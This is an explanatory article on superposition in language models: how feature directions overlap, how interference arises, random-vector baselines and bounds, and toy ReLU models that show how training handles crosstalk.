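# Near-orthogonality and interference between feature directions in language models

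## Feature directions and interference

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At every stage of its computation, it represents each token by a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers, called the token's activation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside neural networks, have found that many properties of text, such as being in French or mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Such properties seem to far outnumber the dimensions of the space. If so, their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, and a component that detects one property will also respond slightly to some others. This disturbance is called interference, and near-orthogonality is the hypothesis that the overlaps between directions, which cause it, are small.

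### The residual stream and the linear picture

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass the vector at each token position through a stack of layers. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Layers "read" the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. The stream does no processing itself. Layers pass information to later layers only through it, so they must share its dimensions.

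The residual stream has few dimensions compared with the number of neurons that communicate through it. In GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019, it has 768 (Wang, 2026, *The Communication Map of a Transformer*). A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons upstream outnumber the stream's dimensions by a hundred to one, as do the neurons downstream. They also saw hints that some neurons free up space in the stream. These neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they detect something in the stream and write its negative.

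The linear picture describes what the stream contains. In the version that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out, each feature i has a direction wᵢ and a strength fᵢ, which is zero when the text lacks the property, and the activation h is the sum

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃ + …

over all N features. The strengths may be complicated functions of the text (many layers of computation may go into deciding that a sentence is sarcastic). Only the final step, from strengths to activation, is linear. The arrangement suits a network built mostly from matrix multiplications, because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature with one dot product.

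Treating each feature as a single direction is an approximation, and in places a poor one. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for calculations such as "two days after Monday". The paper keeps near-orthogonality but applies it to small subspaces instead of single directions. Most measurements of overlap still assume one direction per feature.

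### Superposition

A space of d dimensions holds at most d mutually orthogonal directions. If the number of feature directions, N, exceeds d, at least one pair must have a nonzero overlap. The overlap is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 0 if they are orthogonal, 1 if they point the same way, and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For example, three directions spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an overlap of −0.5. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" to mean representing more features than there are dimensions.

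The counting argument guarantees only one overlapping pair of features. For example, 769 features in 768 dimensions could consist of 768 orthogonal directions and a duplicate of one of them. The duplicate would be useless, because nothing downstream could tell the two features apart. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), therefore uses a stricter definition. Every feature in the set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover the strengths of all of them to a stated accuracy.

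Many neurons respond to several unrelated features, but this alone does not show superposition, because features can share neurons even when their directions are orthogonal. For example, if two features each lie along a different neuron's axis, rotating both directions by 45 degrees in the plane of those axes makes both neurons respond to both features, but the directions remain orthogonal. Evidence that features overlap therefore has to come from comparing their directions.

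### Reading one feature among several

Suppose that all the directions have length 1 and that a later component reads feature j by taking the dot product of h with wⱼ. Substituting the sum for h gives

readout of j = fⱼ + Σ fᵢ (wᵢ · wⱼ),

where the sum runs over every active feature i other than j. Feature j contributes its own strength, and every other active feature contributes its strength times its overlap with j. The second part is the interference, or crosstalk.

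Suppose a feature has strength 1, and three other features, also of strength 1, have overlaps with it of 0.1, −0.05 and 0.2. Its readout is 1 + 0.1 − 0.05 + 0.2 = 1.25, which is 25% too high. If the three others have strengths 3, 1 and 2 instead, the readout is 1 + 0.3 − 0.05 + 0.4 = 1.65. If the first feature is then absent from the text, its readout is still 0.65, and a component that cannot discount small values would respond as though the feature were weakly present. A fourth interfering feature with an overlap of 0.9 would not change any of these readouts while it was inactive.

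Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish positive interference, which raises the readout, from negative interference, which lowers it. In the example, the two kinds partly cancel. In the worst case they do not cancel, and the error can reach kμ if k other features are active, each with a strength of at most 1, and no overlap exceeds μ in size. A low k limits this error, so the hypothesis relies heavily on sparsity, which means that any one passage tends to express only a few of the possible features.

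Interference can destroy information that no readout can recover. If the three features at 120 degrees to each other in a plane are all active with equal strength, their directions sum to zero, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them.

### Where the directions come from

Nobody can look up the wᵢ of a trained model. Researchers work with three kinds of vector in their place.

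The last matrix of a language model holds one unembedding vector for each token in its vocabulary. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) gives the probability of token y after context x as proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is the token's unembedding vector. These vectors come straight from the weights, so they need no fitting, and their function is certain. Because they represent tokens rather than concepts, researchers subtract one token's vector from another's to find concept directions. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates a definition by Park and colleagues under which a concept such as male-to-female has an unembedding direction if the differences between paired tokens' vectors ("queen" minus "king") all point the same way.

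To find a probe direction, a researcher chooses a concept, collects activations on texts with and without it, and then either fits a linear classifier and keeps its weight vector or subtracts one group's mean activation from the other's. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the theory of language models, gives the example of Marks and Tegmark's "truth direction", with which a linear probe separates true from false statements across varied topics. The classifier and the difference of means estimate different things. If activations are linear combinations of feature directions, the difference of means is a multiple of the concept's direction plus a multiple of the direction of every other feature whose average strength differs between the two groups. For example, if the true statements in the data set are longer, the difference includes part of the length direction. A classifier's weight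 vector can tilt away from these other directions when that improves accuracy.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild activations from a large dictionary of vectors, using only a few of them at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Each unit of the SAE, or latent, has an encoder vector and a decoder vector. The strength of latent i is ReLU(encoder vector · h + bias), where h is the activation and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rebuilt activation is the sum of the decoder vectors, each multiplied by its latent's strength, plus a constant. Training penalises both the error of the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the latents. Templeton and colleagues take the decoder vectors, scaled to length 1, as the feature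 directions.

Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. Roughly 65% of these were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million in use. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token. With k = 300, the worst-case bound allows an error of 3 even if overlaps are only 0.01, which is three times the value of a feature at full strength. So either the overlaps have mixed signs and their contributions mostly cancel, as they would for random directions, or something downstream filters out the crosstalk, or both.

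It is less clear how closely decoder vectors match the directions that the model uses. The dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, so their reconstructions missed up to 35% of it. A result from Korznikov and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, raises more doubt. SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting points score close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

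### The vector that writes and the vector that reads

The readout formula above used the same vector wⱼ twice, once for writing feature j into the activation and once for reading it. Elhage and colleagues built their toy models this way, partly to avoid ambiguity about which direction belongs to a feature. Nothing forces a trained transformer to do so. Each of its neurons reads along one vector and writes along another, and the weights behind the two are separate parameters. With a separate reading vector vⱼ, the readout becomes

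readout of j = fⱼ (wⱼ · vⱼ) + Σ fᵢ (wᵢ · vⱼ),

and interference depends on products between one feature's writing vector and another's reading vector. The overlap of two writing vectors no longer appears anywhere.

Garg and colleagues illustrate the point with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose the writing vectors are (1, 0) for cat and (0.6, 0.8) for happy, which have a large overlap of 0.6. Reading cat along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for the cat vector and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 for the happy vector. Reading happy along (0, 1.25) gives 0 for the cat vector and 1 for the happy vector. Both features are recovered exactly, despite the overlap. However, the reading vectors have length 1.25 instead of 1, so they amplify any other noise in the activation by a quarter.

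Features can remain readable even when their writing vectors overlap heavily, so measuring the writing vectors alone can be misleading. Garg and colleagues start from a set of nearly orthogonal vectors and add the same long vector to all of them to get the writing vectors. To get the reading vectors, they add a different long vector, nearly orthogonal to everything else, to the original set. If the added vectors are three times as long as the originals, the writing vectors have overlaps of about 0.9 with one another, as do the reading vectors, while a feature's own writing and reading vectors have an overlap of only about 0.1. With enough dimensions, every sparse combination of features can still be read to within the chosen error.

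Applying an invertible linear map to all the writing vectors and its inverse transpose to all the reading vectors leaves every dot product between a writing and a reading vector unchanged. The computation therefore stays the same, ignoring the normalisation step that transformers apply before each read, but the cosines between writing vectors can change a great deal.

Decoder overlap is thus a proxy for interference, and a better one when the vectors are short. Garg and colleagues prove that if all writing and reading vectors have length close to 1 and the errors are close to zero, each feature's two vectors must nearly coincide and different features must be nearly orthogonal. Whether a trained model meets that condition has to be measured. An SAE's encoder vectors do not settle it, because they are what the SAE uses to read features, while the model uses later attention heads, neurons and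 unembedding vectors.

Using separate vectors to write and read features reduces interference but does not eliminate it. Shi and colleagues consider N uncorrelated features of equal variance whose directions spread evenly over d dimensions. Reading along the writing vectors gives N/d times the squared error of the best reading vectors, a factor of ten when there are ten features per dimension. The best reading vectors still leave an error proportional to N − d. For sparse features, Garg and colleagues show that the number of dimensions needed by a fixed linear readout grows almost as the square of k, the number of features active at once, even when both sets of vectors can be chosen freely.

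### From overlap to harm

"Features interfere" can mean that two directions overlap, that the overlap disturbs a readout on real text, or that the disturbance changes the model's output or raises its loss (its average error in predicting the next token). Each claim requires different evidence, and showing one does not establish the next.

Overlap between feature directions is a geometric property that can be computed from the vectors alone, without running the model, so it is by far the best measured of the quantities discussed here. In Wang's terms, a map of the weights shows the channels that the weights permit rather than the traffic on them.

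Showing that interference disturbs a readout requires activations from real text and a component of the model that actually reads the affected direction. The two features need not occur together. If a direction for Hebrew text overlaps by 0.3 with one for DNA sequences, every Hebrew passage adds something to a linear readout for DNA, though the two almost never appear in the same text. The effect depends on how often and how strongly the interfering feature is active, and on whether the component reading the other direction applies a threshold high enough to filter it out. Overlap can also be useful. In toy models that Shi and colleagues review, features that tend to occur together come to point in similar directions and help to reconstruct one another, so part of what the formula counts as crosstalk is correct information.

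A disturbed readout may do no harm, because later layers may discard the disturbance or because it may only move probability between equally good continuations. Shi and colleagues state that the bounds on overlap do not directly bound the loss on a task. Establishing harm requires an intervention. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note that they ask readers to treat as preliminary, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) propose deleting the virtual weight between two features and measuring the change in loss. The virtual weight is the direct linear effect of one feature on the other through the matrices that link them. It is a real weight if removing it makes predictions worse, and an interference weight if removing it helps or makes no difference. This test is easy in a toy model, but with ten million features in each of two layers it would take 10¹⁴ deletions, each with its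 own measurement of the loss. Olah and colleagues therefore use heuristics that are easier to compute, such as the size of the weight or its average effect.

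## The overlaps expected of random vectors

In 768 dimensions, an overlap of 0.1 between two feature directions is almost three times the typical overlap between two directions picked at random. Judging a measured overlap therefore requires comparing it with a random baseline, the overlaps between directions drawn at random from a stated distribution. The simplest choice is the isotropic distribution, in which every direction is equally likely. One example is N = 24,576 vectors in d = 768 dimensions, the size of an SAE dictionary with 32 latents for each dimension of GPT-2 small's residual stream.

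### Two random directions

Let u and w be independent isotropic vectors of length 1. Rotating the space leaves all overlaps unchanged, so we can assume that w points along the first axis. The overlap is then u₁, the first coordinate of u. Since u is equally likely to point in opposite directions, u₁ has a mean of 0. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have the same mean, so the mean of u₁² is 1/d. The overlap therefore has variance 1/d and standard deviation 1/√d, which is 0.0361 for d = 768.

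The probability density of an overlap t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2). In high dimensions, this is close to a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. About 95% of random pairs in 768 dimensions have overlaps between −0.071 and 0.071, or angles between 86 and 94 degrees. The root-mean-square overlap (the square root of the mean squared overlap) is 1/√d, which Luisto (2025), in *A Short Survey on Almost Orthogonal Vectors*, incorrectly gives as the expected cosine similarity of two random vectors. The expected cosine similarity is zero, and the mean absolute overlap is about 0.8/√d, or 0.029 in 768 dimensions.

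The vectors need not be exactly isotropic for this to hold. In *Outperforming Word2Vec on Analogy Tasks with Random Projections*, Demski, Ustun and colleagues (2014) made random vectors for words by choosing every entry uniformly between −1 and 1 and rescaling each vector to length 1. These vectors tend to point towards the corners of a cube, but their overlaps still have mean 0 and variance exactly 1/d because the signs of their entries are independent.

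### The closest pairs in a large set

A set of 24,576 vectors contains about 302 million pairs, so a few of its overlaps will be far larger than the typical one. The chance that a given overlap exceeds t in size is at most 2 exp(−dt²/2). Garg and colleagues multiply such a bound by the number of pairs, which gives at most N² exp(−dt²/2) for the chance that any pair at all exceeds t. This falls to 1 at

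t = √(4 ln N / d),

which is 0.23 in the example. The estimate is slightly high. Solving for the t that just one pair is expected to exceed, with the exact distribution, puts the typical largest overlap near 0.21. Because N enters only through its logarithm, the largest overlap grows slowly as the set grows, and even a million vectors would raise the estimate only from 0.23 to 0.27.

The same reasoning applies to a single vector and its nearest neighbour, the vector it overlaps with most. Each vector has 24,575 possible neighbours, and the largest overlap among them is typically about 0.14. An overlap of 0.14 between a feature and its nearest neighbour is therefore no more than chance would produce.

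### The smallest overlaps possible

Careful arrangement can reduce the overlaps, but only to a limit. Put all the overlaps, including each vector's overlap of 1 with itself, into an N × N table (the Gram matrix). The diagonal entries add up to N, and so do the eigenvalues. Since the vectors lie in d dimensions, the matrix has rank at most d, so at most d eigenvalues differ from zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, d numbers with a fixed total have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The squared eigenvalues therefore add up to at least d × (N/d)² = N²/d. In a symmetric matrix, the squared entries have the same total as the squared eigenvalues. Subtracting the N ones on the diagonal gives the bound that Shi and colleagues state for N > d:

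Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)² ≥ N²/d − N = N(N − d)/d,

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs with i ≠ j. There are N(N − 1) such pairs, so the mean squared overlap is at least (N − d)/(d(N − 1)). The largest overlap cannot be smaller than the root-mean-square, which yields the Welch bound:

largest |wᵢ · wⱼ| ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))).

For three vectors in a plane this is 0.5, which the arrangement at 120 degrees attains. For the 24,576 vectors it is 0.0355.

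Sets that minimize the sum of squared overlaps are called tight frames. Their Gram matrices have d equal nonzero eigenvalues, so they use all d dimensions equally. If a tight frame also reaches the Welch bound, its overlaps all have the same size, and it is called an equiangular tight frame. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) notes that such frames can exist only if N is at most d(d + 1)/2, which is 295,296 vectors for d = 768. Staying within this limit does not guarantee that one exists.

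### What the root-mean-square overlap misses

In the example, random vectors have a root-mean-square overlap of 0.0361, which is only 1.6% above 0.0355, the minimum for any arrangement. In general, the minimum is about √(1 − d/N) times the random value, so the two are clearly different only when N is not much larger than d. With 1,536 vectors in 768 dimensions, the minimum would be 0.0255, while the random value would still be 0.0361.

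A set of vectors can also reach the minimum and still be packed badly. For example, 32 copies of each of 768 orthogonal vectors form a tight frame, with the minimal root-mean-square overlap of 0.0355, yet no readout could distinguish a vector from its 31 duplicates. Liu and colleagues found that mean squared overlaps between unembedding vectors roughly follow 1/d. This does not show that training arranged the vectors well, because badly packed vectors can have the same mean, and random vectors follow 1/d too.

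Other statistics can distinguish these cases. The mean overlap of 24,576 isotropic vectors has a standard error of about 0.000002, so even a mean of 0.001 would be clear evidence that the vectors share a component. The tail of the distribution also helps, because an isotropic set of this size would almost never contain an overlap of 0.3. Nearest-neighbour overlaps can show local structure that has little effect on averages over all pairs. If every vector had one partner at an overlap of 0.5, the root-mean-square would rise only from 0.0361 to 0.0362, but the typical nearest-neighbour overlap would rise from 0.14 to 0.5.

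### How many directions fit

The formula for the largest overlap can also be used to estimate how many random vectors fit in a space if no overlap may exceed μ. The number is about exp(dμ²/4). Because it grows exponentially with d, people often say that a model has room for exponentially many nearly orthogonal features. But μ²/4 is small, so d must be large for the number to be large. For μ = 0.1, the formula gives about 7 vectors in 768 dimensions, far fewer than the 768 axes, which are exactly orthogonal. It gives about 28,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions and about 2 × 10¹³ in 12,288, the width of GPT-3.

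Writers often cite the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma here, which guarantees that a linear map into relatively few dimensions can nearly preserve the distances between any given set of points. Luisto applied the lemma directly to 768 dimensions and found that it guarantees only 13 vectors with overlaps below about 1/3, while the formula above gives almost two billion. The lemma gives a much weaker result because it preserves the distances within an arbitrary set of points, which is much harder than keeping orthogonal vectors nearly orthogonal.

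Upper limits on the number of nearly orthogonal vectors are harder to find. Luisto calculated how many caps of a suitable size would fit on a sphere by area alone, which gives a limit of about 10¹³⁴ vectors with overlaps below 0.1 in 768 dimensions. The same method gives a limit of 10¹¹⁶ for exactly orthogonal vectors, when the true maximum is 768, so it is useless as an estimate. Luisto's simulations suggest that between 1,000 and 100,000 vectors are attainable in practice.

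The Welch bound is far more restrictive for very small overlaps. If no overlap may exceed 0.01, at most 831 vectors fit in 768 dimensions, only 63 more than with exact orthogonality. "Nearly orthogonal" is therefore uninformative unless the tolerance is stated. There is hardly any room for superposition when the tolerance is well below 1/√d, but a great deal when it is several times 1/√d.

### Crosstalk from many active features

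Suppose that k features with random directions are active at strength 1, and a component reads another feature that is absent. The readout should be 0, but it is the sum of k independent overlaps, each with mean 0 and variance 1/d. This crosstalk has variance k/d and therefore standard deviation √(k/d), which is 0.26 for k = 50 and d = 768. Giving the active features random signs doesn't change the standard deviation. If their strengths differ, the sum of the squared strengths replaces k.

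Demski and colleagues relied on this cancellation. They represented a word by summing the random vectors of the words found near it, and observed that the dot product of this sum with any one of those vectors is approximately the number of times the corresponding word occurred.

Crosstalk of 0.26, compared with a true signal of 1, still causes many false detections because there are 24,526 absent features, each with its own readout. If a component treats a feature as present whenever its readout exceeds 0.5, it will miss about one of the 50 active features and wrongly detect about 600 absent ones.

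Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions would prevent all such errors at once. Fix the set of k active features, then draw all N directions at random. Without other noise, every readout is within ε of the correct value with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2N/δ).

For 50 active features, an error below 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the guarantee requires about 6,200 dimensions, eight times as many as in the example. In 768 dimensions, it covers only six active features. The formula is somewhat cautious, since a normal approximation would require about 5,100 dimensions. Vompa tested this approximation with 40,000 simulated trials at each of many settings, and it closely matched the observed failure rates when failures were rare.

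### Combinations that add up badly

These figures apply when the active features are chosen without regard to their directions, and an unlucky choice can cause much more interference. Suppose the active features are the 50 that have the largest positive overlaps with one inactive feature. In the random example, those overlaps average only 0.11, so every pair is still close to orthogonal. But they sum to 5.7, nearly six times the signal that the inactive feature would produce if it were present. This is why Shi and colleagues warn that pairwise separation does not by itself guarantee that sums can be read.

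Features also don't activate at random. If features that occur together have similar directions, their contributions to crosstalk have the same sign, so the crosstalk grows in proportion to k instead of √k.

Garg and colleagues set the strictest requirement, that one fixed linear readout keep every error below ε for every combination of at most k features. The worst-case error is kμ, where μ is the largest overlap, so it is enough to keep μ below ε/k. Random directions achieve this with on the order of k² log N dimensions. In the example, with ε = 0.5, the formula for the largest overlap gives about 400,000 dimensions. The guarantee is of no use here, because 24,576 dimensions would be enough to give every feature its own orthogonal direction. It is useful when few features are active, and for k = 5 it requires about 4,000 dimensions.

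Garg and colleagues prove that d must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(N/k), so no choice of writing and reading vectors can do much better than random vectors. Their proof uses Noga Alon's theorem that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries everywhere else must have high rank. The matrix of dot products between reading and writing vectors has rank at most d. If d is too small, any sufficiently large group of features must therefore contain a pair whose interference exceeds ε/k. By a counting argument, some feature then receives this much interference from each of at least 2k others. At least k of these shift its readout in the same direction, so activating k of them together causes an error above ε.

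Garg and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for features that are either on or off and a readout that only has to separate the two cases with a threshold. Adding a bias and an increasing activation function therefore cannot substantially lower the requirement.

Compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, shows that a more elaborate decoder can recover k active features out of N from on the order of k log(N/k) dimensions. To do this, the decoder searches for the feature strengths with the smallest total absolute value that reproduce the observed activation. A neuron cannot run such a search in one step. Elhage and colleagues note that their toy models also decode less powerfully than this, so compressed sensing's lower bounds on the number of dimensions apply to those models too.

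The k² result applies to the worst combination of features. Shi and colleagues stress that average accuracy on a particular distribution of features can behave differently. A trained model could perform well while failing on combinations that never occur in text. Whether k² or k is the relevant growth rate depends on which features occur together, and we cannot tell that from the overlaps alone.

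### Uneven spaces and effective dimension

Vectors in language models are seldom spread evenly across directions. Luisto measured a mean overlap of 0.27 between the token embeddings of GPT-2 small, more than seven isotropic standard deviations above zero. Nearly every pair of tokens would therefore count as unusually similar against an isotropic baseline.

This tendency to favour some directions is called anisotropy. Even if the vectors have no common mean, it increases their overlaps. Let x and y be independent draws from a distribution with mean zero, and let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of its covariance matrix, which are the variances along its principal axes. In those axes, the dot product is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. These products are uncorrelated, and each has mean 0 and mean square λᵢ², so

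mean of (x · y)² = Σ λᵢ².

Each vector has a mean squared length of Σ λᵢ. Dividing by the square of that length turns the dot product into a cosine (exactly if all the vectors have the same length, and approximately if their lengths vary little). The mean squared overlap is then 1/d_eff, where

d_eff = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ².

The effective dimension is the number of equally used dimensions that would give the same spread of overlaps. It equals d when all the eigenvalues are equal and approaches 1 when one is much larger than the rest.

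A few high-variance directions can greatly reduce the effective dimension. Suppose that 758 of the 768 dimensions have variance 1 and the other ten have variance 50. The eigenvalues then add up to 1,258 and their squares to 25,758, so the effective dimension is 61 instead of 768. The root-mean-square overlap rises from 0.036 to 0.13. If feature directions follow this distribution and each feature is read along its own direction, the crosstalk from 50 others has a standard deviation of √(50/61), or 0.9, instead of 0.26.

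For any set of N unit vectors w, the mean squared overlap, counting each vector's overlap with itself, equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the average of wwᵀ. Random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real ones will therefore have almost the same root-mean-square overlap. Agreement between the two sets on this statistic gives no information about how the individual vectors are arranged.

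### Choosing a baseline

A good baseline keeps the properties of the data that could produce overlaps for uninteresting reasons and randomises the rest. The main baselines differ in which properties they keep.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random vectors | Number of vectors and dimensions | Chance overlaps in an evenly used space |
| Isotropic random vectors, after centring the real ones | Number of vectors and dimensions | A component shared by all the real vectors |
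| Covariance-matched random vectors | Mean and covariance | Anisotropy along any axes |
| Coordinates shuffled between vectors | The values found in each coordinate | A few coordinates with unusually large or uneven values |
| Concept labels shuffled before fitting probes | Activations and fitting method | Directions that the method finds when there is no concept |
| The same method on an untrained model | Architecture, text and method | Overlaps that arise without training |

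Centring means subtracting the average vector from every vector and rescaling the results to length 1. The case for centring is strong for unembedding vectors, because subtracting one fixed vector from all of them changes every token's score by the same amount, so the shared component has no effect on the predicted probabilities. The case is weaker for feature directions inside the model. In the construction by Garg and colleagues, all writing vectors share a long component, which is harmless only because the reading vectors are nearly orthogonal to it. Centring a set of feature directions assumes that the model's reading vectors are also nearly orthogonal to the component being removed.

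Covariance matching is more demanding, and it can remove the effect under study. If related features form clusters, the clusters make the covariance uneven. The matched random vectors have the same unevenness, so the baseline already includes part of the clustering. The comparison then shows only structure beyond the covariance, such as nearest neighbours that are closer than those among the matched vectors. Whitening goes further and changes the overlaps themselves, because it rescales the space until its variance is equal in all directions.

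Shuffling each coordinate separately removes the correlations between coordinates but preserves large variances in individual coordinates. The result depends on the choice of axes, so this baseline is most useful when a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Shuffling labels is a better baseline for probe directions. With random labels, a difference of means is the difference between the averages of two random groups of activations. Such differences have a covariance proportional to that of the activations, so their root-mean-square overlap is about 1/√d_eff, where d_eff is the effective dimension of the activations. Two probes for unrelated concepts can therefore overlap by much more than 1/√d merely because their activations vary mostly along a few directions.

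The broadest control is an untrained model, which processes the same text through the same architecture with random weights. Its activations may have a very different effective dimension from those of the trained model, so a difference in overlaps could come from anisotropy alone. Comparing the two effective dimensions helps show whether it does. For SAEs, a dictionary with random decoder vectors is a related check on the method.

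A baseline can only help explain why an overlap exists. Two overlaps of the same size cause the same amount of crosstalk, even if a covariance-matched baseline fully predicts one and not the other.

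## Toy models in which the features are known

The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers also study toy models, whose features they invent. They train a small network to represent these features in fewer dimensions than there are features, then read the learned directions and biases from its weights. These experiments show how training can deal with interference, although a language model may deal with it differently.

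### The ReLU autoencoder

The toy model that Elhage and colleagues trained in *Toy Models of Superposition* takes in a list of N feature strengths. Each strength is zero with a fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise falls uniformly between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a d-dimensional vector h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … and then estimates each strength from it:

estimate of fⱼ = ReLU(wⱼ · h + biasⱼ).

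The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by the importance of its feature. Training sets the directions and the biases. The vectors need not have length 1, and a length near 0 means the model does not represent that feature.

Without the ReLU, the network learns the d most important features, gives them orthogonal directions and drops the rest. If all features are equally important, the loss of this linear version is proportional to

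Σ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the first sum is the cost of representing features badly and the second, over all ordered pairs, is the cost of interference. Keeping d orthogonal features and dropping the others costs N − d. No other arrangement costs less, so a linear model gains nothing from superposition.

The ReLU changes this when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent five features of varying importance in two dimensions. Dense features again led to two orthogonal directions. At 80% sparsity, the four most important features formed two antipodal pairs, in which one feature's vector is the negative of the other's, and the model dropped the fifth. At 90% sparsity, all five formed a pentagon.

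### How a ReLU removes negative crosstalk

As sparsity increases, inputs with just one active feature come to dominate the loss. Suppose that feature i is active with strength 1 and the features are equally important. The error is then

(1 − ReLU(|wᵢ|² + biasᵢ))² + Σ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + biasⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the inactive features j. If wᵢ · wⱼ is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU turns the crosstalk into 0, which is the right answer for an inactive feature. Negative overlaps therefore cost nothing on such inputs.

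Three feature directions can lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first feature is active, the three readouts are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU corrects them to 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are active, the readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU corrects the third to 0, but interference between the first two leaves their readouts at half the correct value.

Shi and colleagues calculate when two features should share one dimension. Each feature is independently active with probability p and strength 1. Giving the dimension to one feature and always reporting the other as absent has an expected squared error of p. Storing the two as an antipodal pair gives h = f₁ − f₂, from which the ReLU decoder recovers both features exactly unless both are active. In that case they cancel and the decoder outputs zero for both, so the expected error is 2p². The pair has the lower error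 whenever p is below 1/2, and at p = 0.01 its error is 50 times smaller.

In the same example, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while the share explained by the ReLU decoder approaches 100% as p falls. A feature can therefore have a mediocre linear probe score even when the network can recover it almost perfectly.

### How a negative bias removes positive crosstalk

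A d-dimensional space can hold at most 2d nonzero vectors without any two having a positive dot product, and d antipodal pairs reach that limit. With more than two features per dimension, some overlaps must be positive, and a ReLU alone does not remove positive crosstalk.

A negative bias subtracts a fixed amount from every readout before the ReLU, so any crosstalk below that amount becomes zero. The drawback is that it also subtracts the same amount from the readouts of active features.

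Suppose that one feature of strength 1 is active, n inactive features each overlap it by 0.2, all vectors have length 1, and every bias is −b, with b between 0 and 0.2. Each inactive feature then has a readout of 0.2 − b instead of 0, and the active one has a readout of 1 − b instead of 1. The total squared error is

n(0.2 − b)² + b².

Its derivative, −2n(0.2 − b) + 2b, is zero at b = 0.2n/(n + 1). For n = 9, the best b is 0.18. Each inactive readout falls from 0.2 to 0.02 and the active one from 1 to 0.82, which reduces the error from 0.36 to 0.036. In general, the best bias makes the error n + 1 times smaller. The error then never exceeds 0.04, no matter how many features overlap the active one, because b = 0.2 would remove all the crosstalk and leave only the active readout's error of 0.2² = 0.04.

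The network can also lengthen its vectors to make up for the shrinkage. In the example, increasing every vector's squared length to 1.25 raises the active readout to 1.25 and the crosstalk to 0.25. A bias of −0.25 then reduces them to exactly 1 and 0. Elhage and colleagues observed this compensation in the pentagon, whose vectors did not have length 1.

The correction is exact only at strength 1. A feature of strength 0.5 has a readout of 0.375, and the model misses any feature weaker than 0.2. Even so, if strengths are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the average squared error with nine overlapping features is 0.013, compared with 0.12 for vectors of length 1 without a bias.

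The bias may not remove all the crosstalk when several features are active. If two active features each overlap the same inactive feature by 0.2, the longer vectors produce a combined crosstalk of 0.5, and half of it remains after the bias is applied. A bias that suits inputs with one active feature is therefore too small for inputs with many, but a larger bias would erase more of the weak but genuine signals.

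These effects explain the change from pairs to a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, each vector has an overlap of 0.31 with its two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two. If the five features are equally important and one of them, chosen at random, is active at strength 1, two antipodal pairs with the fifth feature dropped have an average error of 0.2. The pentagon's average error is 0.19 without a bias and 0.06 with the best bias, about −0.21. When two features are active, the pairs do better, with an average error of 0.8 compared with 1.1 for the pentagon with that bias. The pentagon therefore has the lower error only when features are rare enough that two are seldom active together.

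### Feature capacity

Elhage and colleagues measure how much of a dimension each feature has to itself by

capacity of i = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over all features, including i. (They call it feature dimensionality.) It is 1 if nothing overlaps the feature and 1/2 for a member of an antipodal pair. The capacities of all features add up to at most d, a result by Scherlis and colleagues that Shi and colleagues review.

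Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions. The features' capacities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of feature directions.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −0.33 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −0.5 | 2/3 |
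| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 and −0.81 | 2/5 |
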